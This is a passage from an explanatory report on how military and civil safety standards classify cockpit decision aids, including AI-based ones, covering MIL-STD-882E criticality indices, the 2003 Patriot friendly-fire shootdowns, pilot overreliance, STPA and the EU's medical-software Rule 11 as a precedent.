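The military threshold for "catastrophic" is lower than the civil one. A modern fighter costs far more than the $10 million threshold, so losing one is catastrophic even if the pilot ejects. Most serious errors in a combat aircraft therefore fall in the top severity category, and the rating for how much control the software has determines how much work the software needs.

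The Department of Defense rates control because software lacks the failure history of hardware. It defines five software control categories:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention before an accident |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that requires the operator to take a predetermined action immediately |
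| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; either way, the system has redundant, independent safeguards |
| 4 | Influential | Generates safety-related information for the operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information |

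These definitions match the ones in the Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook of 2010, according to Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the new standard. A matrix combines the control category with the severity category to give a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
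| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", which is the minimum analysis and testing that the developer must do:

| Index | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
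| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

Like a civil assurance level, the index determines how thoroughly developers must check for mistakes and is not a failure rate. But a military program can field software without finishing the required tasks. The program manager must either pay for the unfinished tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that a designated official can accept the risk. If the risk is high or serious, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

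The method limits how much a manufacturer gains by assuming that the pilot will catch errors. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for program offices and contractors, tells engineers to use the worst-case severity before any mitigation and to consider the pilot only when choosing the control category. For a catastrophic failure, moving from "autonomous" to "influential" changes the index from 1 to 3, which still requires two kinds of analysis and in-depth testing. Under the civil method, giving full credit for the pilot's ability to catch errors can reduce the assurance level from A to D.

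### Is the contact hostile?

Suppose a fighter pilot's radar detects an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, too far to see. A decision aid compares the aircraft's speed, height and radar signature with those of known types, checks for a reply to an electronic identification signal, and labels the aircraft "hostile". It is a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. The aid can't fire a missile, but the pilot accepts the label and shoots the aircraft down, killing two people.

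The outcome is catastrophic, so the index depends on the control category:

| Control category of the aid | Index | Analysis required, besides in-depth testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Influential | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |

Under the standard's definitions, the aid doesn't belong in category 4, "influential", though a manufacturer going by the category names would choose it because the label influences a pilot who makes the decision. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense limits to marginal or negligible consequences. A label that could get someone killed is "safety-critical". Read strictly, the standard excludes any aid with catastrophic consequences from category 4, even though the matrix has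 an index for that combination.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), safety engineers at two US Navy laboratories, read the standard the same way in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They write that when software provides safety-critical information and a failure could be catastrophic, category 3 is the safest category available. The lowest-priority index the aid could receive is therefore 2.

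To qualify for category 3, the system must have several redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. Three safeguards that the manufacturer might cite all fail if the contact's transponder is dead. The fighter gets no reply when it interrogates the contact again, the surveillance aircraft tracking the contact gets no reply either, and the controller who must give permission to fire sees an unidentified aircraft. A schedule of friendly flights would be a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the transponder.

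Category 2 becomes plausible when the pilot has no time to think. Suppose the contact is approaching fast, the aid displays "hostile" with a cue to fire, and the pilot's orders are to fire at once in that situation. The pilot is then carrying out a predetermined action immediately, as the definition requires. The definition fits imperfectly, because it describes a display that prompts the operator to prevent an accident, while here the prompted action causes one. A collision avoidance instruction or a warning to pull up from terrain fits better. Both are formally advice, yet they would fall in the same category as software that controls hardware.

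The definitions also don't clearly cover an aid that provides safety-critical information without several independent safeguards but gives the pilot a few minutes to consider it. Such an aid would be too dangerous for category 4 and too poorly protected for category 3, and it wouldn't require the immediate action described in category 2. The diversion aid could be one example. The cautious choice would be category 2, but a manufacturer could argue for category 3 by counting the crew as safeguards.

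A guidance-only appendix to the standard gives some support for counting people as safeguards. It rates a defect in finished software by how many independent, functioning interlocks or human actions remain to keep it from causing a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is serious if one remains, medium if two remain, and can be low if three remain. A pilot who checks the label and a controller who checks it separately would make the risk medium. If the pilot trusts the label and the controller trusts the pilot's report, neither is an independent check, and the risk is high. The appendix doesn't specify how often a person must catch the error to count.

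The main text is stricter about training. It ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with design changes first, then engineered devices, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying on the last group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A manufacturer that responds to overreliance only by telling pilots to cross-check the label is therefore using the least effective kind of measure.

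### Which harms count?

The standard is about mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or loss of equipment, or environmental damage. The errors of a tactical aid can also lose a battle without causing a mishap:

| Error | Possible result | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a friendly aircraft hostile | Pilot shoots it down | Mishap, catastrophic |
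| Labels an airliner hostile | Pilot kills civilians | Mishap, catastrophic |
| Recommends a turn into another friendly aircraft | Collision | Mishap, catastrophic |
| Labels an enemy friendly | Enemy escapes | Mission failure, not a mishap |
| Labels an enemy friendly | Enemy shoots the pilot down | Combat loss, assessed as a matter of survivability |

A pilot who shoots down a friendly aircraft fires deliberately but doesn't intend to kill a friend. Nagy and Sivapragasam treat a similar mistake as a mishap. They invented a system in which two robots recognise a particular person and deliver hazardous packages, and they class delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic. The robots probably stand in for weapons.

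The last row is harder to justify. When the enemy kills a pilot, the pilot's own side did not intend that death either, so a literal reader could call it a mishap. But military engineers usually leave enemy action to survivability specialists. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, shows the traditional arrangement, with threats and survivability in a separate lane from system safety.

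This division can distort the design of an aid. Suppose an aid assesses 900 friendly aircraft and 100 enemies. With a strict threshold for "hostile", it mislabels one friend and misses 20 enemies; with a looser one, it mislabels nine friends and misses five enemies. A safety assessment limited to mishaps favours the strict threshold because it counts the mislabelled friends but not the 15 extra missed enemies, any of which might kill the pilot. Someone has to consider both kinds of error together, even if different offices assess them.

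Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm to the standard and listed mitigating that harm among the requirements that a program may have to meet (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). It followed a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. Hales lists no change to the control categories or the matrix. The severity table already counted any death as catastrophic, so the change mainly makes it harder to overlook civilians.

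Air Sight's developers placed the vehicle-recognition aid at level D under the civil approach. If a crew could attack a vehicle based on the label Air Sight gave it, an engineer following MIL-STD-882E would instead start from a catastrophic outcome and assign a software criticality index of 2 or 1.

Engineers must also consider timing errors. The joint services guide covers what happens if a function is unavailable, malfunctions, or acts out of sequence or at the wrong time. For the hostile-contact aid, a correct label that arrives after the missile has been launched is as dangerous as a wrong one. Engineers rate the severity of each failure separately and assign the function the most severe rating.

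### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system operated by soldiers, but their task resembled that of the pilot in the example. The system's computers classify each object the radar detects and show the result to the operators as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes.

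The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that a battery protecting an airfield shot it down, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The Register (2004) reports the British finding that the soldiers were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

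The second was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. According to a military summary in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence coordination centre, a higher headquarters, which also wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, examined these incidents and a third in which an American fighter attacked the radar of a Patriot that had tracked it. The panel concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that the soldiers should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

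The finding about autonomy supports the critics of low ratings for decision aids. The operators received a classification and decided whether to fire, which could formally put the software in category 3. But they had a minute to act, no good alternative source of information and a habit of trusting the computer, so their decision added little protection. Category 2 fits better, and an analyst could argue for category 1.

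However, a stricter category might not have prevented the deaths. Poor identification and missing links between sensors are problems of requirements and architecture, which developers must analyse even at index 3. The military also already knew about the underlying problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested a remedy outside the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriots couldn't distinguish a missile from an aircraft, they needed much more restrictive rules for firing.

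The shootdowns also show how much a risk rating can depend on the unit of exposure. MIL-STD-882E lets a program count accidents per flight hour, per missile fired or by some other measure. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties in the campaign, so the rate per sortie was

2 ÷ 40,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The standard's example scale calls this "remote", and a remote catastrophic accident is a serious risk. But Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Of the 11 objects they hit, the share that was friendly was

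2 ÷ 11 = 0.18, or 18%.

On the same scale, this is "frequent", which makes the risk high. The rate per sortie measures how dangerous it is for a pilot to fly near a Patriot, but the second figure is more relevant to judging whether operators should trust a "missile" label before firing.

### What happens when the aid uses AI?

MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on AI, but developers can in principle still use it to classify an AI aid, because severity and control don't depend on whether engineers wrote the rules or a model learned them. Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in this part of the method. Developers run into difficulty afterwards, when they try to do the work that the index requires.

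At index 1, the developer must analyse the code, which reveals as little about a neural network as the civil coverage tests do. The Navy engineers think it would probably be impossible to complete all the tasks for an AI function whose failure could be catastrophic. Index 2 requires analysis of the design but not the code. The engineers ask what analysing the design means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

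The engineers say a function needs special attention if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample smaller than the full range of cases it will handle. The hostile-contact aid would meet both conditions if its developers trained it on simulated and recorded radar tracks. For such functions, the engineers recommend asking whether conventional code could do the job instead.

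If AI is necessary, they advise making it less autonomous, with category 3 as the goal. The developer should document whether a person or conventional technology can check the AI. This creates an incentive similar to the one under EASA's limit on learned models. Adding a person to the design can improve the index from 1 to 2 and remove a task that the developer can't complete, but the danger stays the same if that person accepts whatever the aid displays. A conventional program that blocks the "hostile" label inside a known corridor for returning aircraft would better justify the improved index.

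Unlike EASA's system, the US system lets a developer who can't complete the tasks for index 1 still field the aid if the responsible official accepts a high risk. This suits wartime, when going without the aid may be more dangerous than using it. It also keeps the risk visible, if the program chose the control category honestly.

### Slow revision, local guidance

The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking", according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a talk that gave the speaker's own views. The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but neither was finished. Green's list of AI system failures includes operators trusting the system too much, losing trust in it or ignoring it. If the new standard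 adopted that view, engineers would have to analyse reliance as part of the system.

A joint working group also considered replacing the standard. It identified 31 possible alternatives from outside the government, found only one worth evaluating, and rejected it in December 2022. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group could still recommend revising, cancelling or partly replacing it. If the Pentagon chose revision, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then start planning 882G. *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, lists 882E with Change 1 as the current version.

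The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a two-page airworthiness advisory (AA-22-02), applies to all Air Force aircraft. It warns that learned software typically can't meet all the usual expectations for verifying safety-critical software. Program offices may therefore need special architectures and tailored certification criteria, and the advisory advises them to consult the service's airworthiness experts early.

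The advisory sets no upper limit on criticality and doesn't discuss operators who rely on AI. It would clearly apply to a network that helps fly the aircraft. Whether it applies to the hostile-contact aid depends on whether the program treats identification as a safety-critical function or only as a mission function, so the classification again determines how much scrutiny the aid receives.

The Army's approach deals more directly with reliance. Mutuel groups AI systems on a scale much like EASA's and expects the Army to field all of them except those whose decisions nobody can override. The office wants to assess the risks from the equipment together with those from how soldiers use it. It plans to adapt its severity and software control criteria to AI, but the briefing does not give the new criteria.

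For the analysis it favours system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which can find hazards that arise when no component has failed. Applied to the hostile-contact aid, the four steps would look like this:

1. Analysts identify the losses that matter, such as the death of a friendly crew.
2. They draw the control structure, including the pilot, the aid, the controller and the links between them.
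3. They look for unsafe actions. Here, the pilot fires at a friendly aircraft.
4. They work out how that could happen. The contact's transponder might have failed, or the pilot's training might have rewarded quick acceptance of the label.

The last step treats the pilot's reliance as a cause to investigate, along with doctrine, training and culture. The method doesn't show how often pilots would accept a wrong label, so it can supplement experiments but not replace them. Mutuel reports that using it on the Army's future helicopters revealed missing interfaces and produced new test cases, but calls it only part of a solution. In the example, the losses that count include those of friendly forces and noncombatants, but not those of enemy fighters.

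### British and European practice

British military rules, much like civil ones, start with the severity of a failure. In a February 2024 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*, the UK Military Aviation Authority told developers to match their assessment of AI to the classification of the associated failure conditions. The notice covered systems with a "direct influence" on flight path, propulsion or safety features.

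The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) dropped the word "direct" and widened this to safety-related systems that have "an influence". The change matters for advice, which affects the flight path only through the pilot. The notice mentions decision support tools in its opening paragraph, but it is unclear whether it covers an aid that affects only the decision to fire. The UK Ministry of Defence's separate policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, has a wider scope that includes software for developing courses of action and "mission tactics engines".

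The aviation authority wants developers to assure AI to the required level, as they would any other technology, with enough evidence of the right kind. It recommends models that stop learning before they enter service, and conventional monitors that keep the whole system within safe bounds. Where AI supports or replaces human decisions, developers must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the new arrangement is at least as safe overall may be enough. For the hostile-contact aid, a fair comparison would be between pilots with and without it, because the aid's accuracy alone would not show the effects of pilots relying on it.

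Elsewhere in Europe, defence ministries have agreed common airworthiness requirements through the European Defence Agency. These follow the structure of EASA's civil rules, but they bind a country only when it adopts them. The accompanying handbook of certification criteria draws on the same American handbook that programs tailor under the Air Force advisory. National authorities therefore have considerable freedom in classifying tactical aids.

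The Swedish manufacturer Saab designed its Gripen E fighter so that the software that keeps the aircraft flying is separate from the software for sensors, weapons and tactics. Engineers can therefore change the tactical software without certifying the flight controls again. In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing used this separation to fly an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in mock combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. A pilot was on board throughout and could take over.

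Separating Centaur from the flight control software protects against some of the agent's errors. If Centaur's software crashes or requests a manoeuvre that would overstress the aircraft, the flight control software can keep the aircraft under control. That is a good argument for assigning the agent a lower level than the flight controls for those failures. The argument doesn't apply to a wrong cue to fire, because the pilot can act on the displayed cue and fire the weapon while the flight controls are working correctly. An engineer using MIL-STD-882E would have to rate Centaur's flying and its firing cues separately, and the cues could receive the stricter index even though they only advise the pilot.

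## How would classification by effect work, and what are the objections?

Under the US military method, engineers rate the worst result of wrong advice before they consider the pilot. Several proposals would bring civil practice closer to this method. Most are research ideas, and one is a principle that EASA has stated, but none yet binds manufacturers of cockpit decision aids. European law already classifies medical software in a similar way.

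### A separate entry for plausible errors

The simplest change would be to the list of failure conditions. At present, an engineer can write a single entry, "aid gives a wrong recommendation", and class it as minor on the grounds that the pilot will notice. Critics of low ratings would add a separate entry for wrong advice that looks right and is followed by the crew. The manufacturer could claim credit for the pilot as a safeguard in that entry only if trials had shown that crews catch such errors.

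No aviation authority appears to require this for decision aids in general, although the FAA comes close when it rates misleading crew procedures as high as catastrophic. In a research example, Alves and colleagues analysed the landing gear of an airliner on which an automated system takes over some of the crew's work. For one hazard, gear that is not down before touchdown, they recorded two outcomes instead of assuming the better one. If the pilots don't know about the problem, the aircraft may crash, which is catastrophic. If they notice it, they go around and the landing is delayed.

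The table does the same for the diversion aid. All the classes are illustrative.

| Failure condition | Example | Class with full pilot credit | Class by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced loss | The aid shows that it has no recommendation | Minor | Minor |
| Obvious error | It recommends an airfield on another continent | Minor | Minor |
| Plausible error, followed | It uses an old wind forecast and weather report, and the crew arrives over a fogbound airfield with 1,300 kg of fuel | Minor | Hazardous |
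| Late advice | It takes 20 minutes to recommend a safe airfield while the crew circles | Minor | Major |
| Omitted option, others safe | It lists two safe airfields and leaves out a third | No safety effect | No safety effect |
| Omitted option, none left | It reports that no suitable airfield is within reach when there is one | Minor | Hazardous |

In the late-advice case, the crew starts with 3,800 kg of fuel, burns 1,000 kg while circling and another 1,500 kg on a 30-minute flight, and lands with 1,300 kg. That is as little as in the plausible-error case, but the airfield is open, so a major rating is reasonable. The crew also knows that no advice has arrived, which is a reason to decide without it.

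Engineers could still assume that pilots will catch obvious errors, but they would have to test which errors crews find obvious. The pilots at Melbourne, for example, accepted a weight that was wrong by 100 tonnes.

One objection is that errors in nearly all information would be classed as catastrophic, since a pilot could crash after believing almost any false reading. In the table, however, half the entries keep their class and none reaches the top one. Engineers would assume only that the crew follows the advice, and would still take account of the time, fuel and alternatives that remain afterwards. Over the Pacific, with only one airfield in reach, the plausible error could well be catastrophic and should then be rated as such.

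### What would a higher class achieve?

Reclassifying plausible errors from minor to hazardous would raise the aid's assurance level from D to B. Sceptics can fairly reply that a higher level does not guarantee better advice, since more careful programming would not have given the diversion aid a newer wind forecast. Alves and colleagues concede that current practices have produced safe aircraft without anyone really understanding which parts are responsible. They also point out that developers can build a neural network's software libraries to DO-178C and still not know whether the network has learned the right things.

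But the severity class also sets the probability target, which makes a large difference for a function that crews seldom use. The reference figure for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour, and crews consult the diversion aid once in 1,000 hours. The tolerated share of wrong recommendations is therefore

10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻³ = 1, or all of them.

An aid that was wrong every time would meet the figure, but the hazardous target of 10⁻⁷ allows only one wrong recommendation in 10,000. A manufacturer facing that target would have a reason to require fresh wind data, add a monitor and test the advice itself.

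Such tests should score the recommended action separately from the reasoning behind it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models that advise on industrial equipment, separates the two because a system can diagnose a problem correctly and still recommend the wrong action. The diversion aid might correctly report that a storm has closed the destination and then recommend a fogbound alternative. A crew that confirms the closure may be more likely to trust the recommendation. *ADMITBench* also treats confidence as something to test, since a confident wrong answer can contribute to automation bias and people may ignore a correct answer that sounds unsure.

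### Matching the effort to reliance

In a September 2026 discussion paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA writes that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". EASA presents this as a general principle and doesn't define reliance there or explain how to measure it.

The same paragraph makes a narrower recommendation for AI tools that approved organisations use, such as maintenance companies. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the organisation may not need to qualify the tool, which means formally showing that it is fit for purpose. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk.

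Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to find cracks in photographs of engine blades. If an inspector examines every blade anyway, the tool may need no qualification. But if the inspector looks only at the blades the tool marks, a cracked blade that it misses will go back into service. DO-178C already applies similar reasoning to the tools programmers use.

EASA does not extend this recommendation to pilots using a decision aid in flight. If it did, crews would have to fully check every recommendation against independent sources for the diversion aid to avoid the extra work. That test is stricter than the one for pilot credit, which requires the crew's task to be reasonable. It would also have to consider what crews actually do rather than what their procedures say, because the crews in the Halifax and Melbourne accidents omitted checks that were in their airlines' procedures.

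Under the general principle, if manufacturers supplied the estimate of reliance, a low estimate would reduce their work, just as pilot credit does now. A safer version would first classify the failure assuming that crews follow the advice, then use reliance to decide how much more evidence to require. An aid that crews use on every flight, with no other source to consult, would need more trials and closer monitoring than one they use once a year after choosing an airfield themselves.

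Manufacturers may object that nobody can predict reliance before an aid is built, but they can at least measure it in a prototype. In the Hanover experiment, Zhang found that pilots who received recommendations were six times as likely to overlook the traffic as those without AI support. The increase was statistically significant, but its size was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39 times.

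A small trial can therefore show a manufacturer that a design encourages reliance, but it can't give a dependable rate or show how crews will behave after five years of good advice. This objection weakens pilot credit more than classification by effect. Pilot credit is itself a prediction, made before the aid enters service, that reliance will be low. An engineer who classifies by effect assumes that crews follow the advice, and so doesn't need to predict their vigilance.

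### Studying the pilot and the aid together

Many hazard analyses focus on parts that break. STPA, the method the US Army's aviation safety office favours, also covers unsafe actions by people and why they might take them.

Alves and colleagues list four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the decision to divert, they might look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example with the diversion aid |
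|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The aid predicts that the storm will clear, so the crew keeps waiting |
| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The crew flies to the fogbound airfield |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew circles until the aid produces an answer |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The crew continues towards an airfield after the weather there has worsened |

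An engineer who asked only whether the aid could name a bad airfield would find the second case but might miss the others. For each case, the analysts then look for circumstances in which the action would have seemed reasonable to the crew. For example, a crew might keep circling because the aid had always answered within a minute.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of STPA for AI systems, found that the search for unsafe actions needed little change. In one of its cases, a false alarm from an early-warning system could sway a doctor's decision. Other unsafe actions came from misuse or poor design decisions, without any technical failure.

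Alves and colleagues recommend STPA as an addition to existing methods. However, they note that it is largely manual and that its results depend on the analyst's skill, and they are unsure whether it would find every hazard in an entirely new kind of system.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method that concentrates on the points where information passes between a person and an AI system. It has five steps:

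1. Draw the activities of the person and the system side by side.
2. Mark each point where one passes information to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point. For example, the output might be inaccurate, change too easily or fail to show its uncertainty, and the person might use it in a way that the designer did not intend.
4. Make each failure specific to the application.
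5. Trace its causes and its effects on the rest of the operation.

Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The imaginary system recommends an order that the controller can't understand in the time available. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system, which the researchers call disuse, or follow it without understanding it, which they call misuse. The same flaw can therefore produce too little reliance or too much. One possible cause of the flaw is that the recommendation changes whenever the input changes slightly.

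The diversion aid could have this flaw if two airfields were each about 40 minutes away and small changes in the wind kept changing which was closer. A crew that saw the recommendation switch three times might stop looking at it, or take whichever airfield was on the screen when they had to turn. The designer could make the aid keep its first choice unless the other airfield became at least five minutes closer or the first became unsafe.

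Larwood and colleagues offer a research idea with an invented example and do not assign severity classes. Their method would help engineers find failure conditions like those in the first table, but the engineers would still have to rate their severity.

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes such analyses of working prototypes in HAIKU, a European research project whose test cases include AI support for crews that have to divert. A designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and at least one pilot or controller go through 160 questions about the design. They also chart who does what at each moment and examine what happens when something goes wrong.

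One example is a broken connection between an AI system that orders runway traffic and the controller's screen. The screen would keep showing the old order, and the controller would not know that it had changed. Classified by effect, this failure is misleading information, even though the AI system itself could be working perfectly.

Each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus some preparation. If four people carried out three analyses at five days each, the total would be

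4 × 3 × 5 = 60 working days.

That is a modest cost for a company that certifies avionics. The company can therefore afford to find out whether an aid belongs in a higher class, even when it cannot afford to develop the aid to the higher level.

### Changing the class in service

A manufacturer's classification could be correct when an aid enters service but wrong five years later because crews have stopped checking the aid's output. Alves and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole assurance process throughout a fleet's life and updating the hazard analysis with the results. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that regulators ask how a company will detect and manage misuse after deployment. None of them proposes a rule that raises the severity class when monitoring shows that pilots rely on an aid more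 than its developers assumed.

Air traffic control already records much of the data such a rule would need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that control systems log every action controllers take. The framework also lists the ways a controller can respond to an AI recommendation, including accepting it, changing it, overriding it or asking someone else to verify it. An airline could log the same responses to the diversion aid.

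The acceptance rate alone would reveal little. The example fleet receives about 3,000 recommendations a year, of which 30 are dangerous. Suppose crews accept all the sound ones. The two kinds of crew would then produce these figures:

| Crews | Dangerous recommendations followed | Total accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | About 0 | 2,970 | 99.0% |
| Relying | 15 | 2,985 | 99.5% |

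Half a percentage point separates safe use from 15 dangerous diversions a year, and ordinary differences in crews' preferences could easily hide it.

A better measure would be how often crews check an independent source before they accept the aid's recommendation. If they opened the weather report in 90% of diversions in the first year and 40% in the third, the airline would have a warning before any accident. The measure is imperfect, since some pilots in the storm experiment looked at the right data and still chose the bad route. But a fall in checking would be good evidence against a claim of pilot credit, though a steady rate would not prove the claim.

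Pilots would also have to agree to the monitoring. ECA and IFALPA say that pilots consent to flight data recording only for safety monitoring and investigation, and that airlines may not pass the data outside the monitoring programme without further consent. The associations oppose using the data for punishment or commercial gain. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what an AI system showed its user at any given time. An airline could probably satisfy both demands by keeping individual records confidential and giving the regulator only fleet-wide figures.

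Deciding what to do when the figures are bad would be harder. A developer can't quickly turn level D software into level B software, because it would have to produce reviews and tests that level D didn't require. If the aid contains a learned model, EASA's present limits would rule out level B. In practice, the regulator could restrict the aid, require an independent monitor, or have the manufacturer remove the recommendation and show only the fuel and weather for each airfield. All of these would be unpopular once airlines had bought the aid and trained crews to use it.

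When nobody can validate an assumption in advance, the FAA starts strict and relaxes later. The same approach would suit severity classes. It would give the manufacturer a reason to collect service data, whereas if the initial class were lenient, the manufacturer would gain by not collecting it.

### Rule 11: a precedent from medicine

Doctors use decision software much as pilots use decision aids, and the doctor makes the final choice. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sorts devices into classes from I, the lowest, to III. Its Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on the harm that such a decision may cause, according to the text that Lexaris reproduces:

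| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

This rule is binding law, and as written it does not lower a device's class to account for the chance that the doctor will spot a mistake. Under an equivalent rule for aviation, the diversion aid would belong in the top class because a bad choice of airfield can kill. The comparison is limited because a medical class mainly determines how much outside scrutiny a device receives and does not set a probability target.

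In practice, the software's official role again helps determine its class. The EU's guidance on the rule makes the class depend almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software is for, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). In an example from the consultancy Cite Medical's *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11*, an app that informs doctors of possible diagnoses falls in class IIa even for the most serious diseases. A version that helps make the diagnosis is in class IIb because the doctor still makes the final decision, and one that diagnoses directly may be in class III.

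A manufacturer of diversion aids could use the same gradation. It might say that its product "lists" airfields, although the product puts one at the top in green and crews nearly always choose that one. An aviation version of Rule 11 would need to base the intended purpose on how the display works and how crews use it.

The distinction between helping and deciding rests on the familiar objection that the professional remains responsible. ECA and IFALPA accept that pilots are accountable for decisions they make with AI, and conclude that pilots must therefore have matching control over these systems and understanding of them. A pilot who can't tell that a wind forecast is six hours old lacks that understanding, even if they are legally in command. Holding the pilot responsible for an accident also wouldn't make it less severe.

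Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, puts the point more strongly in a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. He writes that a person who only signs off on what a machine proposes is "not a safeguard but a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with error messages that explained little, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

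The parallel between the Therac-25's operators and a pilot who trusts good advice is loose, because the Therac-25 delivered the radiation itself and its operators learned to dismiss warnings. In both cases, though, a person can give formal approval without checking anything. Dickerson's criticism applies less to a pilot who chooses an airfield first and then uses the aid to test that choice.

### The cost of moving up

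Criticism of Rule 11 also gives some idea of what manufacturers might say about a similar rule in aviation. The law firm Gleiss Lutz calls Rule 11 heavily criticised and notes that it leaves virtually no medical software in class I. This does little to support the fear that everything in aviation would move to a higher class, because it results from a minimum that aviation need not copy. Rule 11 starts at class IIa for any software that informs diagnosis or treatment, however slight the possible harm. The civil aviation scale has no such minimum, so an aid that recommends a cabin temperature could stay at level D or lower.

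The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend Rule 11. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the aim was to bring the classes closer to clinical risk and to avoid high classes for software that has little effect on patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). The Commission wants to follow an international table of risk categories, but Alkhayat admitted that turning a table into legal language was "very complicated".

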